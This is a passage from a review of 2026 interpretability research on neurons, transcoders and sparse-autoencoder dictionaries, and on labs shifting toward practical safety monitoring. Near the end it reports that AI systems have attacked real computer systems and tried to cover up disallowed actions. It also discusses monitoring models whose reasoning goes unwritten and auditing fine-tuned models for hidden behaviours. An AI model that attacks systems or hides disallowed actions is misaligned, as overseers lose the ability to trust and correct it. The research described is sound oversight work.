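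Of the 87 latents, 63 closely matched neurons and 24 did not. The team considers the 24 leftovers of incomplete training, since removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But removing the 63 alone reduced accuracy only to 75.2%, a much smaller drop than removing all 87 caused. The 24 may therefore be a backup that matters only when the 63 are removed, rather than leftovers.

The results for line breaking are more mixed. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that each fire at a certain distance along a line of text. Gemma 3 4B has similar latents, and seven of the eight clearest ones at layer 20 follow the activity of a single neuron. With a looser filter and all layers included, only 27 of 142 latents were neuron features.

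The dictionary was more useful in another case, in which Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". The model activates three neurons in layer 22 that also respond to other things, while the transcoder has latents that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary evidence that a dictionary can separate concepts that individual neurons mix.

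### Goodfire's argument against superposition

On 15 October, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, rejected the main reason for training dictionaries in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that neurons are seldom arbitrary mixtures, so superposition was the wrong explanation for most of the confusing neurons.

The alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing and comes to detect related things during training. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. A well-known neuron in an image model fires on cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata reinterprets it as responding to V shapes, including flames and foxes' faces.

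If superposition is the explanation, a network short of neurons should combine unrelated concepts in single neurons, whereas Cammarata expects each neuron to cover a broader concept, such as all cars. Across image models spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller models had broader but still understandable neurons. Changing the architecture of one such model, while keeping its size and training data the same, also made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its final layer easy to interpret.

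For language models, the essay relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do. Roughly 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata says the number depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

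Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The two percentages don't measure the same thing, because the definition and the tools changed substantially.

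Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions in a newsletter, makes a similar point about the contrast between 1.7% and 90%, and considers the work important but overhyped. Some of the most enthusiastic responses came from OpenAI employees. One reader noted that interpretability researchers were much calmer. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture". He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its example neurons still seemed to have more than one.

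Nanda's other objection is that even if every neuron had a clear label, the labels would reveal little about what combinations of neurons do. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

Even if each neuron were interpretable by itself, SAEs would still have a role on the residual stream. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, all writing to a stream with 2,560 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap.

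### Predicting neurons from descriptions

Goodfire followed with a more detailed study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass, which raised the language-model loss by 2.9%. The strongest 7.8% of activations therefore account for most of what the neurons do, although Gao and colleagues found with GPT-4 that a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large reduction in training compute.

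The team then judged neurons by their role instead of by the topics of the texts that activate them. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons caused it to fire and which later neurons used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one dominant mode. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Texts that seem unrelated can belong to the same mode if the model uses the neuron the same way in each, which partly explains why the results look so much better than older ones.

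AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The team tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- When the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, this repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired at best.
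- From the description, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most informative because it shows that the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. Distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text is easier, particularly when the neuron responds to an unusual topic. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

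Later in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project done through Anthropic's fellowship program. They chose neurons based on which texts activate them and what they add to the model's output, without training anything. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. SAE latents had also done worse than trained classifiers on this kind of task. The neurons steered the model's behavior about as well as trained methods did.

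Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. Earlier in the year, Singhal and Kumar had looked for such behavior with the Gemma Scope 2 CLTs and couldn't separate it from harmless changes in format. The two studies used different models and behaviors, so their results don't show which method is better. But one advantage of neurons is that the same ones exist before and after fine-tuning, and no reconstruction error confuses the comparison.

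### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) explained that Anthropic's team had moved away from its main long-term goal of understanding models completely by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

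One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. People who read a model's written reasoning may therefore miss more problems, so monitoring the model's internal activity is more urgent. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and the team now puts considerable effort into finding out why.

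Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which it published in the same month as Gemma Scope 2, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring the results. Between them, the two companies had produced the CLT method, the circuit-tracer library and both Gemma Scope suites, so they are likely to make fewer large releases of this kind.

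Their new priorities need different tools. A monitor has to run on every conversation and flag a particular problem, and a complete dictionary for every layer uses more compute than that requires. Investigators trying to learn why a model took a certain action could still use an attribution graph, but they would need it only for that model and incident.

Anthropic's recent open releases include the J++ lens, a tool that shows which concepts a model is representing at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released its code, weights and a Neuronpedia demonstration in *Circuits Updates*. The lens averages how small changes in a layer's activity affect later computation, leaving out groups of tokens that give noisy results, and produces a single matrix per layer. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than earlier lenses did.

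The work on neurons could reduce demand for open dictionaries more directly, because anyone who downloads an open model already has its neurons. The download doesn't include descriptions of them, but Goodfire published an online atlas of neurons with its November study. Dictionaries will probably remain in demand for early layers and narrow concepts, where neurons did worst. Most of the new dictionaries in 2026 came from outside the two companies.
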